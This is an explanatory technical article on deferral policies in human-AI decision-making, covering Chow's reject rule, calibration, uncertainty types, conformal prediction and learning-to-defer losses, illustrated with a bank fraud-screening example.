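# Deferral policies in human-AI collaboration and when to switch between them

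## What does it mean for an AI system to defer to a human?

A deferral policy is a rule that determines, for each case, whether an AI system or a human decides. Organisations need such a rule when they have too many cases for people to review but leaving all of them to software would be too risky. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives fraud detection and credit scoring as examples.

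A bank might accept applications for new accounts online and use routine checks to flag some as possible fraud. A machine-learning model, trained on past applications whose outcomes are now known, then reviews the flagged ones. The model can accept an application, decline it, or send it to one of the bank's fraud analysts. A fraudster who gets an account costs the bank money, while an honest applicant who is turned away may be left without a bank account or access to credit. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a public dataset built around a very similar arrangement, with fifty simulated analysts and synthetic applications generated from real ones.

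In research on deferral, "expert" refers to the analyst's role and doesn't imply that the analyst is right. Analysts miss fraud and turn away honest people, some are better than others, and the same analyst may judge two similar applications differently on different days. Analysts also bring things the model lacks. Leitão and colleagues mention that analysts can learn from a handful of examples and have information that nobody has put into a form a model can process.

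Suppose the bank receives 200 flagged applications on an average day and has five analysts who can each review eight, for a total capacity of 40 a day. The deferral rate, which is the share of cases that go to humans, then cannot exceed 20%, and the coverage, which is the share that the model decides, cannot fall below 80%. This capacity applies to each day, not to the month as a whole. If 70 applications should go to an analyst on Monday and only 10 on Tuesday, the average is 40 a day, but the model still has to decide 30 of Monday's applications, and 30 of Tuesday's review slots go unused. Alves and colleagues therefore divide their data into batches and set a limit for each analyst in each batch, with some analysts absent.

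Limited capacity also changes which assignments are best. An analyst who outperforms every colleague on every type of application would review all of them if time were unlimited. If that analyst can review only eight a day, Leitão and colleagues point out that they should get the applications the others are most likely to get wrong. A deferral policy that considers one application at a time cannot make this trade-off.

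### Deferral and advice

Deferral and advice both combine a model and a person, but *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what the system allocates. A system that defers allocates authority, so the analyst decides only the deferred applications and no human looks at the rest. When the system allocates information instead, it is giving advice; the analyst decides every application, and the system affects only what the analyst sees beforehand. The same prediction can serve either purpose, and *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) treats automating a decision and selectively assisting a human as two uses of one AI output.

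When deciding whether to defer, the bank needs to know whether the model or the analyst is more likely to be right about an application. When deciding whether to give the analyst the model's prediction as advice, it needs to know whether analysts do better with it than without it. Giacchetta and colleagues call this difference in performance the value of information. It can be negative, because a wrong or confusing prediction may lead an analyst away from a correct judgement.

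Suppose that for some type of application the model is right 90% of the time, analysts working alone 80%, and analysts who see the model's prediction 84%, because they often overrule it. A deferral policy leaves these applications to the model, so 90% of the decisions are correct. An advisory system shows analysts the prediction, so 84% are correct, but a person has looked at every application. Whether human review is worth six fewer correct decisions per hundred depends on how much the bank, its regulator or its customers value it, which accuracy figures don't measure.

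Real systems combine deferral with advice. *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (2023) objects to deferral because it leaves people to resolve the hardest cases without help, and proposes that the machine supply written guidance instead. The objection applies more to textbook deferral than to fraud work, where analysts see the model's score as one piece of evidence among several, as Leitão and colleagues describe. A bank can give an analyst both the decision and the model's advice. This is still deferral, because the model decides the remaining applications without a human.

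Deferral also differs from abstention. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) list several options for a system whose prediction looks unreliable: give no output, pass the case to another model, pass it to a human expert, or report the uncertainty to the user. A model that gives no output avoids an error but leaves the case undecided. Deferring to a human assigns the decision to a person, so the quality of deferral depends on that person as well as on the model.

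### Calibration

Deferral policies usually use probabilities. The model gives a confidence with its answer, and some systems also estimate the probability that an analyst would be right. These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model or analyst is right.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains calibration with ten predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.7. If seven are correct, the model is calibrated at that level. If only four are correct, it is overconfident. A fully calibrated model's accuracy matches its confidence at every level.

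The difference affects whether the bank should give the work to the model or to its analysts. Suppose the ten predictions are for flagged applications of a type that analysts judge correctly six times in ten. Based on the model's stated 0.7, the policy leaves all ten with the model. The bank then gets one more correct decision than it would have from the analysts if the model gets seven right, but two fewer if it gets four right, and nothing in the model's output would warn the bank of the loss. Overestimating the analysts' accuracy also loses correct decisions, by sending analysts applications the model would judge better, and it uses up review time.

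The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose that besides the ten predictions at 0.7, four of them right, the model made ten at 0.9, nine of them right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, and each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.15. Perfect calibration gives zero. A frequent complaint about ECE is that it depends somewhat on the number of bins.

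A model can have a low ECE without being accurate or useful for deferral. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero. The bank's equivalent would be a model that marks every flagged application as fraudulent with confidence 0.7, in a period when 70% of them are. That confidence is correct on average, but the bank can't use it to pick the 40 applications that should go to analysts, because all 200 have the same score. A deferral policy therefore also needs confidence that is higher on the cases the model gets right than on those it gets wrong.

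### Two kinds of uncertainty

Now suppose that two flagged applications each receive a fraud probability of 0.5.

Suppose a model gives two applications to a bank the same 0.5 probability of fraud. One lists a recently changed address, a prepaid phone number and an ordinary income. The training data contain thousands of similar applications, about half of them fraudulent, so the 0.5 is a well-supported description of a mixed group. The other application came through a partner's app that the bank connected last week, with a type of identity document that appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has almost no evidence to support its 0.5.

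The ambiguous but familiar application is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or overlap in the data and which more data of the same kind would not remove. The unfamiliar application is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists gaps in the training set as one of its sources, so this uncertainty should rise where training examples are sparse. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the contrast by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer an even chance, as they would for the coin. They could look up the word's meaning in a dictionary, but they have no similar way to find out how the coin will land.

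A standard formula splits total uncertainty into these two parts. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for an even chance and zero for a certainty. Suppose two accounts of how fraud works fit the bank's training data equally well. For the familiar application, both give a fraud probability of 0.5. Learning which account is true would not change that probability, so the whole bit is aleatoric. For the unfamiliar application, one account gives 0.95 and the other 0.05. The average is again 0.5 and the total again one bit, but learning which account is true would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.29 bits. The 0.71 bits this would remove are epistemic.

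A score of 0.5 alone doesn't show this difference. A model can also score an unfamiliar application, one unlike anything in its training data, at 0.95 or 0.02. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that trained models often fail on particular inputs despite high confidence. Epistemic uncertainty concerns how far to trust a score, whatever its value.

The common textbook labels, "irreducible" for aleatoric uncertainty and "reducible" for epistemic uncertainty, can both mislead. Measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty (*JUCAL*, 2026). For example, applications that look identical on the form may be easy to tell apart once an analyst has phoned the applicants' employers. The label "reducible" doesn't specify which data would reduce the uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains after any amount of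 further data from the same source, even though a single observation from another source removes it. At the bank, another million applications through the old website may reveal nothing about fraud through the partner's app, whereas investigating a few applications from the app could reveal a good deal.

The source of the model's uncertainty starts to matter once the system can pass a case to an analyst. If the model had to decide every application itself, the source might not matter, since 0.5 would lead to the same choice either way. An analyst who sees only the form will probably do no better than the model on the familiar application, so deferring it helps mainly when the analyst can obtain more information. On the unfamiliar application, an analyst may be able to reason from general experience of documents and fraudsters. But the bank has no record of how well its analysts do on such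 applications, so any estimate of their accuracy is itself an extrapolation.

### Three decisions

A system that defers involves three separate decisions, and discussions of deferral often run them together.

The decision closest to the application itself is whether to accept or decline it. The probability of fraud is not enough to settle this, because accepting a fraudulent application and declining a legitimate one are not equally harmful. In the FiFAR set-up, the model's cut-off for treating an application as fraudulent is a score of only 0.051, chosen so that the model wrongly flags 5% of legitimate applications. An application can therefore be declined even when it is far more likely to be legitimate than fraudulent.

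A deferral policy determines whether the model or a human answers. Two policies can send the same application to different places even when the model's answer is the same. Suppose the model's confidence in its answer is 0.6, and past records suggest that an analyst would be right about such an application with probability 0.55. Rejection learning, which goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970, uses only the model's own uncertainty, so a bank with a confidence threshold of 0.7 sends the application to an analyst. Under learning to defer, or L2D, which *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced as a form of rejection learning that takes the human's performance into account, the application stays with the model because 0.6 is more than 0.55.

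L2D has made the better choice if both estimates are sound. For the application from the partner's app, though, the 0.6 and the 0.55 would both come from data about other kinds of applicant, and comparing them might be worse than ignoring them and calling an analyst. The bank therefore also has to choose which policy decides who answers, which is the switching question. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues argue that no single deferral policy is reliable under distribution shift, when the data a system meets in use differs from its training data, and that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should guide the choice. In a thesis of the same title, Pearson (2024) describes one such arrangement, in which familiar cases go through L2D and cases that look unlike the training data go straight to a human.

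Policy switching can apply to one application, a day's batch, or a whole period, such as the weeks after the bank opens a new channel. It changes the rule that divides work between the model and the analysts but leaves both as they are, unlike what Ruggieri and Pugnana call dynamic model selection, where a system picks the most competent of several models for a case. Policy switching can therefore go wrong even when the model is accurate and the analysts are skilled, if the system relies on a comparison of the two in conditions where it no longer holds, or abandons a sound one because of a false alarm.

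## How can a system defer on its own uncertainty alone?

Rejection learning needs a probability for each possible answer, a penalty for a wrong answer and another for calling a human. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for combining them.

### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a right answer a loss of 0 and a deferral a loss of d. If the model's most probable answer has probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. Deferring has a lower loss when d is less than 1 − p, so the system should defer when p is below 1 − d.

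With d = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. Suppose the bank's model gives a flagged application a 0.85 probability of being honest. Accepting it has an expected cost of 0.15 and calling an analyst costs 0.1, so the model should defer. At 0.95 the model should decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the choice depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With two labels the top probability is never below 0.5, so a deferral that costs 0.5 or more is never worthwhile.

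The rule also works when some errors cost more than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, in which the system finds the answer with the lowest expected cost and defers if that cost exceeds d. Suppose accepting a fraudster costs 1 and turning away an honest applicant costs 0.1. For the same application, the expected cost of accepting is 0.15 and that of declining is 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085. The model should now decline it without calling an analyst, even though the applicant is probably honest.

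A bank that finds it hard to quantify d can instead cap the error rate on the cases the model decides and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that all three versions lead to a threshold on the same expected cost. With 40 review slots for 200 applications, the bank defers the 40 with the highest expected cost. When all errors cost the same, only the order of the applications matters, so even a badly calibrated model can choose the right 40 if it ranks the applications correctly.

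Chow's proof assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. That could help a bank whose model is always somewhat overconfident about honest applicants. It helps much less with an application unlike the training data, where the error in the probability could be any size.

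### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for withholding an answer. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model can't tell the labels apart, either because they overlap or because the model is too simple, as when it draws a straight boundary between groups that a curve would separate. More data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novelty rejection applies when a case is too different from the training examples. The cause can be a gap in the training set, a broken sensor, a change in the population, or an input designed to mislead the model.

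Ruggieri and Pugnana match ambiguity rejection to aleatoric uncertainty and novelty rejection to epistemic uncertainty. The match is imperfect when a model is too simple, because its errors come from the choice of model rather than from randomness in the data.

An ambiguity rejector needs the model's output, but a novelty rejector can filter inputs before they reach the model. It estimates how common similar inputs were in the training data, which requires no labels, and rejects an input if that density is below a threshold. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a healthcare system that uses an outlier score to withhold predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

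*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows why one score can't serve both purposes perfectly. Chow's rule needs total uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic together, because an error is equally bad whatever its source. The best score for detecting novelty is the probability of an input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution, and neither probability depends on how hard the input is to label. A familiar application with even odds of fraud has high total uncertainty but no novelty. An application from the partner's app may be novel yet so obviously fraudulent that the model classifies it correctly. If the bank defers every novel application, it gives up some correct automatic decisions to avoid relying on model probabilities it has little reason to trust.

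### Estimating the uncertainty

The softmax score is the estimate that takes the least computation. A neural network computes a raw score for each label, and the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the final values add up to 1. Raw scores of 2 for "honest" and 0 for "fraud" become 0.88 and 0.12. The larger value, 0.88, is p in Chow's rule.

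Temperature scaling can improve the calibration of softmax scores. It divides all raw scores by one constant, which engineers fit on held-out data. Dividing by 2 would lower the 0.88 to 0.73. With two labels, this doesn't change how applications rank by confidence, so a bank that always defers the 40 applications with the lowest confidence would still defer the same 40.

A softmax score comes from a single set of network weights, so it can't show how much other weights that fit the training data equally well would disagree. Better calibration doesn't solve this. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a calibrated model can still be confidently wrong when the data shift.

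Engineers can measure the disagreement with a deep ensemble. They train several networks, often five, on the same data from different random starting weights, and average their probabilities. Suppose the five give an application fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.6. Under the entropy formula, total uncertainty is 0.97 bits, of which 0.45 is epistemic uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the networks. If all five had given 0.6, the average would be the same but there would be no epistemic uncertainty.

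Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the de facto gold standard, because networks with different starting points settle on different solutions. However, training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one. An ensemble can also miss a new kind of application, since all five networks learned from the same applications and may not disagree about it.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this during prediction. It runs the same application through the network perhaps 30 times, averages the outputs and uses their spread to measure uncertainty. But all 30 versions come from one trained network, so their predictions tend to be too similar for cases far from the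 training data. The dropout rate also affects both the spread and how closely the network fits its training data.

Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) also needs only one training run. It tracks the weights during the last phase of training, fits a normal distribution to them and draws sets of weights from it. The system makes a prediction with each set and again uses the average and the spread. All the draws lie around one solution, so SWAG can be well calibrated on familiar data and still be poor at recognising unfamiliar data.

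*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) compared uncertainty methods on images and found that ensembles did best on most tasks, with dropout slightly ahead of the other low-compute methods. For nearly all models, the epistemic estimate was much smaller than the aleatoric one. The study suggests that when a method's predictions lack variety, some epistemic uncertainty is counted as aleatoric. A policy that uses only the epistemic estimate would then miss cases it should defer.

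The best method for estimating uncertainty depends on what the estimate is for. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about fifty human labels each. They ranked the methods by how well each found avoidable error, meaning error beyond that of the best possible predictor. This ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking for choosing which predictions to withhold, but only 0.18 and 0.04 with the rankings for detecting images from other datasets. A bank that picks a method because it detects novel inputs well therefore can't assume the method will also be good at finding the model's ordinary mistakes.

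Those tests leave out the person who receives the deferred cases. Konuk, Welch and colleagues included doctors in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, which used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients. About 14 of 66 doctors had assessed each examination. The researchers sent cases below a certainty threshold to a doctor and counted both the model's and the doctors' errors. They compared seven kinds of model, and with a suitable threshold every combination of model and doctors did better than either alone.

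The choice of method mattered little in hospitals that had contributed training data. On a summary measure with a maximum of 0.5, the seven methods scored between 0.388 and 0.394, and plain softmax tied for first. In two hospitals that had contributed none, ensembles scored highest, at 0.380, compared with 0.368 for plain softmax. These small gaps are weak evidence for any one method, because the test set from familiar hospitals had only 278 patients and each model's reported score used whichever certainty measure worked best for it. Still, the results suggest that a bank could start with softmax scores and consider an ensemble if it expects applications unlike those in its training data.

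### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into a set of plausible labels. Suppose the bank sets aside a calibration set of 99 past applications with known outcomes that it didn't use for training. For each application, it computes a score for how badly the model did on the true label, for instance 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. The bank then chooses a tolerated miss rate, α, of 10% and takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as its threshold.

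If this threshold is 0.7, the prediction set for a new application contains every label with a score of at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An application with probabilities of 0.85 for "honest" and 0.15 for "fraud" gets a set containing only "honest". If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both labels.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 90% if the new application and the calibration applications are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new application's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the true label only if that score is among the ten largest, which happens at most 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the model's sets will then often contain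 several labels.

The 90% is an average over all cases, as Gillis and Trappenberg stress. If 180 applications come through the website and 20 through the partner's app, the sets could contain the truth for 92% of the first group and only 72% of the second. If the calibration set has no applications from the app, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

If a deferral policy accepts the model's answer whenever the set has one label, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can be more than α. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive this share for two labels by subtracting the share of empty sets from α and dividing by the share of one-label sets. Suppose 160 of the bank's 200 sets have one label and 40 have both. A set with both labels can't miss the correct one, so all 20 expected misses fall among the 160, and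 12.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 80 sets had one label and the other 120 had both, 25% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

With two labels and the score used here, the one-label rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold. The model decides when its top probability exceeds 0.7 and defers otherwise. Chow's rule would set the threshold from costs, whereas conformal prediction sets it from past scores and a tolerated miss rate.

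Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a two-label set as ambiguity and an empty set as novelty. That makes sense if the score is, for example, the distance to the nearest past application with the same label, or if the sets come from a separate density estimate for each class, because an unfamiliar case is then far from every group. It doesn't work if the score is 1 minus the label's probability. With a threshold of 0.4, a label would need a probability of at least 0.6 to be included, so an ambiguous application with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would get an empty set. If the model gave one label a probability of 0.95 on a novel application, the set would contain only that label, and the model would decide the case.

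### Choosing an expert without training a rejector

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, build a complete deferral policy from these sets. If the set has one label, the system accepts it. If it has several, the system looks up each expert's past answers and keeps only the cases where both the true label and the expert's answer are in the set. It then picks the expert with the highest share of correct answers among these cases, which Bary and colleagues call segregativity. If the set is empty, the system picks the expert with the best overall accuracy. It breaks ties by choosing an expert at random or the cheapest one.

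Suppose the set for a photograph is "cat" and "dog". One expert is right 95% of the time overall but in only 36 of 40 past cases that involve just these two labels. Another is right 90% of the time overall but in 39 of those 40, so the photograph goes to the second expert. The score ignores some relevant mistakes. If that expert often calls cats "deer", those cases aren't counted because "deer" isn't in the set. The bank has only two labels, so a two-label set contains every possible answer and segregativity is the same as overall accuracy.

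Bary and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets. In CIFAR-10H, 2,571 people each labelled 200 photographs in ten classes, with an average accuracy of about 95%. ImageNet16-H has 1,200 photographs in 16 classes, labelled by 145 people with an average accuracy of about 86%. Each test used 1,000 images for calibration and the rest for evaluation. The researchers repeated it with 20 or 40 random splits, three existing neural networks and three conformal scores. The table gives results for one network, VGG-11-BN, with the conformal score that gave the method its highest accuracy on each dataset.

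| Who decides | CIFAR-10H accuracy | Sent to people (of 9,000) | ImageNet16-H accuracy | Sent to people (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.39% | 0 | 97.51% | 0 |
| Random annotator for every image | 94.87% | 9,000 | 85.88% | 200 |
| Best annotator for every image, chosen in hindsight | 98.95% | 9,000 | 96.21% | 200 |
| One-label rule with a random annotator | 96.91% | 2,364 | 97.76% | 5 |
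| One-label rule with the most accurate annotator | 99.03% | 5,991 | 98.15% | 9 |
| One-label rule with segregativity | 99.57% | 5,645 | 98.56% | 11 |

The method beat both the model and the best annotator on each dataset. On CIFAR-10H, however, it sent 63% of the images to people, and with another network, DenseNet-161, its most accurate setting sent about 96%. The paper's headline claim of up to 11 times less expert workload refers to images per consulted annotator. The method spreads images over many people, while the best-annotator baseline sends them to a few. A bank with five analysts and 40 review slots would gain little from spreading the work this way.

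The gain on ImageNet16-H is about one percentage point, or two images in a test set of 200. The dataset's annotators worked from heavily distorted versions of the photographs, while the model classified the originals. None of the baselines is a trained L2D system, so these results don't show whether the method would outperform one.

The results also use the value of α that gave the highest accuracy, which a real user wouldn't know in advance. A revised version of the paper replaces ImageNet16-H with HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, and chooses α on 700 held-out images that experts have labelled. It estimates the experts' strengths from another 800 labelled images per expert for CIFAR-10H and 140 for HAM10000. So the method doesn't require training a rejector, but it does require a lot of expert labelling. Its practical advantage is that an organisation can replace the model, or add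 an expert whose record it knows, without retraining anything.

### When the human is worse

The main weakness of deferring on the model's uncertainty alone is that the human may be even more likely than the model to get the case wrong. Chow's rule uses the same d for every case. Suppose an analyst's time costs 0.04 and analysts are wrong about 6% of applications on average, which makes d = 0.1. The application at 0.85 then goes to an analyst. But if analysts are wrong about 30% of applications of this type, deferring it has an expected cost of 0.34, more than twice the 0.15 expected cost of the model's answer.

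Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Konuk and colleagues found that doctors made more errors where the model was less certain. Beyond some point, sending more patients to doctors made the combined results worse. In familiar hospitals, the best share of patients for the model to handle was 60% for one type of model and 95% for another. The best share for doctors was larger in unfamiliar settings, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on the original data may not work there.

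The method of Bary and colleagues reduces this problem by picking the expert with the best record on the labels in question, and by using a choice of α that can shift work towards the model when the experts are weak. When the researchers kept only the less accurate annotators in CIFAR-10H, the best α rose, which made the sets smaller and left more images to the model. But α is the same for every image, and the method never compares the chosen expert with the model on a particular set of labels. If the model can tell cats from dogs 90% of the time and the best available annotator only 85%, a photograph with both labels in its set still goes to the annotator.

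## How can a system learn when the human is more likely to be right?

Learning to defer (L2D) replaces the fixed penalty for deferring in Chow's rule with a case-by-case estimate of how likely the expert is to be right. An L2D system has a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or defer to an expert.

### The optimal rule

Let x be what the system knows about a case, y the correct label, h(x) the classifier's answer and m the expert's answer. The rejector's output r(x) is 0 if the classifier decides and 1 if the expert does. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the combined 0-1 loss as

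L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. At most one of the two products is non-zero for any case, so L is the error rate of the classifier and the expert as a team.

The rejector can decide separately for each x, so the average loss is lowest when it makes the best choice at each x. A classifier that answers with label k is wrong with probability 1 − P(y = k | x), so it should give the most probable label. Let p be that label's probability, and let a be the probability that the expert is right about a case with these features. The expected loss is 1 − p if the classifier decides and 1 − a if the expert does, so the system should defer when a ≥ p. If calling the expert adds c to the loss, the system should defer when a − p ≥ c. If a is the same for every case,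 the rule becomes rejection learning with one fixed threshold, as *Predict Responsibly* proves.

Suppose that on application A the bank's model is right with probability p = 0.70 and analysts are right with probability a = 0.60. On application B, p = 0.90 and a = 0.97. The optimal rule leaves A to the model and sends B to an analyst. A confidence threshold of 0.8 does the opposite. No other threshold gets both right, because keeping A with the model requires a threshold of 0.70 or lower and sending B to an analyst requires one above 0.90. Over 100 applications of each type, the 0.8 threshold gives 60 + 90 = 150 correct decisions on average, and the optimal rule gives 70 + 97 = 167.

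The probability a depends on x, which includes only the information available to the system. An analyst who phones an applicant's employer may be right far more often than the form alone would allow, but a averages the analyst's accuracy over everything such calls might reveal. Because x also contains no date, the rule can't account for changes in analysts' accuracy over time unless the rejector takes time as an input.

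### A loss that a network can learn from

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The 0-1 loss gives no such direction because a small change in the weights usually changes no decision, so the error rate stays the same until some case switches from right to wrong or from the model to the expert. Finding the exact minimum is also NP-hard, even in simple settings. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum should lead to the same decisions.

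*Predict Responsibly* trained a network with two outputs, a prediction and a probability π of deferring. Its loss is (1 − π) times the model's loss plus π times the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag extended this loss to more than two labels and showed that it is not consistent, meaning that minimising it may not give the optimal rule even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. In their test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a system trained with it learned never to defer, because the model's loss fell towards zero during training while the expert's stayed constant.

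Their alternative treats deferral as one more label. With K labels, the network computes K + 1 scores, and a softmax turns them into shares q that add up to 1. The loss for one training case is

−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

The term −log q(y) is the usual classification loss, which falls as the correct label's share, q(y), rises. The other term applies only if the expert was right, and it falls as the share for deferring, q(defer), rises. When the expert was wrong, only the classification loss remains, and raising q(y) lowers q(defer) because the shares have a fixed total.

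Suppose the scores for an honest application are 2 for "honest", 0 for "fraud" and 1 for "defer". The shares are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the analyst was right, the loss is 0.41 + 1.41 = 1.82. This loss is lowest when "honest" and "defer" each have a share of one half, so training raises the score for "defer" and lowers the other two. If the analyst was wrong, the loss is 0.41 and training raises only the score for "honest".

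Averaged over many cases with the same x, the loss gives each label a weight equal to its probability and gives deferral a weight of a, for a total of 1 + a. A weighted sum of negative logarithms is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights, so at the optimum each label's share is its probability divided by 1 + a, and q(defer) is a / (1 + a). Dividing all the weights by 1 + a doesn't change their order. For application A, the shares are 0.44 for the more probable label, 0.19 for the other and 0.38 for deferring, so the model decides. For application B, they are 0.46, 0.05 and 0.49, so an analyst decides.

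Consistency guarantees apply to fully flexible models. Realizable H-consistency concerns the models an engineer actually trains. It requires that if some classifier and rejector of the chosen kind make no errors together, minimising the surrogate should find such a pair. Mozannar and Sontag show that the mixture loss from *Predict Responsibly* has this property for linear models and neural networks, even though it is inconsistent. Their own loss lacks the property, as do its extensions to several experts, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025).

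### Should the classifier adapt to the expert?

The optimal rule compares two probabilities, so a simpler method would train one model to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert is right. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this method is also consistent, but that it doesn't let the classifier adapt to the expert. Suppose the classifier can only draw a straight boundary, and the data contain two groups that need different boundaries. If the expert is always right about the larger group, the classifier should concentrate on the smaller one. A classifier trained separately is fitted to both groups and may not fit either well.

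In 200 simulations of this kind, the joint method beat the two-model method by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only with the classification term removed for every case the expert had got right. With the term at full or half weight, it only matched the two-model method. Any weight other than 1 also makes the loss inconsistent. A more practical benefit of joint training is that one network needs less data than two. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy and the two-model method 62.3%.

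In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue against a classifier that specialises in the cases it expects to keep. It will be weakest on the cases it was expected to defer, and it has to decide those too when analysts are absent. This is a serious objection for a bank whose review capacity changes from day to day. Training the classifier on every case loses some accuracy on normal days but gives the bank a usable model when few analysts are available.

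### When the expert's accuracy comes out above 100%

Choosing who decides only requires the right order of scores, but a bank that has to ration review slots also needs the size of the difference between a and p. With the softmax loss, the system has to compute a from the share for deferring: a = q(defer) / (1 − q(defer)). The result is a valid probability only if the share is at most one half. If the analyst's true accuracy is 0.9, the share should be 0.47. If an overconfident network outputs 0.55 instead, the formula gives an accuracy of 122%.

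In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who correctly classified 75% of images from five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of images from the other five. The expert's estimated accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Capping these estimates at 1 made them valid probabilities, but it left an expected calibration error of 7.58% and made the expert appear to have no chance of being wrong on many images.

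Their one-vs-all loss replaces the shared softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no predictions, one for each label and one for whether the expert is right. A sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), turns each score g into a probability between 0 and 1, and the loss sums the errors of all K + 1 predictions. A wrong answer from the expert lowers the deferral score directly, whereas in the softmax loss it does so only through competition with the correct label. The new loss is also consistent, and in the same experiment it reduced the ECE to 3.01%. The disadvantage is that the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, so a model could give "honest" 0.8 and "fraud" 0.4.

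*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) proves that any loss of this form can produce impossible estimates if it treats deferral exactly like another label, so softmax itself is not the cause. The label probabilities must add up to 1, but the expert's accuracy is separate and can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The paper's asymmetric softmax computes the label probabilities from the label scores alone. To estimate the expert's accuracy, it divides the exponential of the deferral score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores except the highest label score. In the example above, with label scores of 2 and 0 and a deferral score of 1, the label probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the expert's estimated accuracy is 2.72 / (1 + 2.72) = 0.73.

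Cao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. The original softmax loss gave an error rate of 18.7% and the asymmetric version 19.3%, a difference within the noise. But the original deferred about 60% of the images and the asymmetric version only 15%. When they capped deferrals at 10%, the original's error rate rose to 59.4%, compared with 22.9% for the asymmetric version and 31.9% for one-vs-all. The cap forced the classifier to label images it would otherwise have deferred, which is what Alves and colleagues worry about. A bank that compares L2D methods by their accuracy with unlimited review could therefore choose one that performs poorly under its actual review limit.

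### Several experts

With several experts, the optimal rule compares the classifier with the expert who is most likely to be right about the case. The softmax loss extends to this setting with one deferral score per expert and one extra term for each expert who was right. At the optimum, all the softmax shares are divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies.

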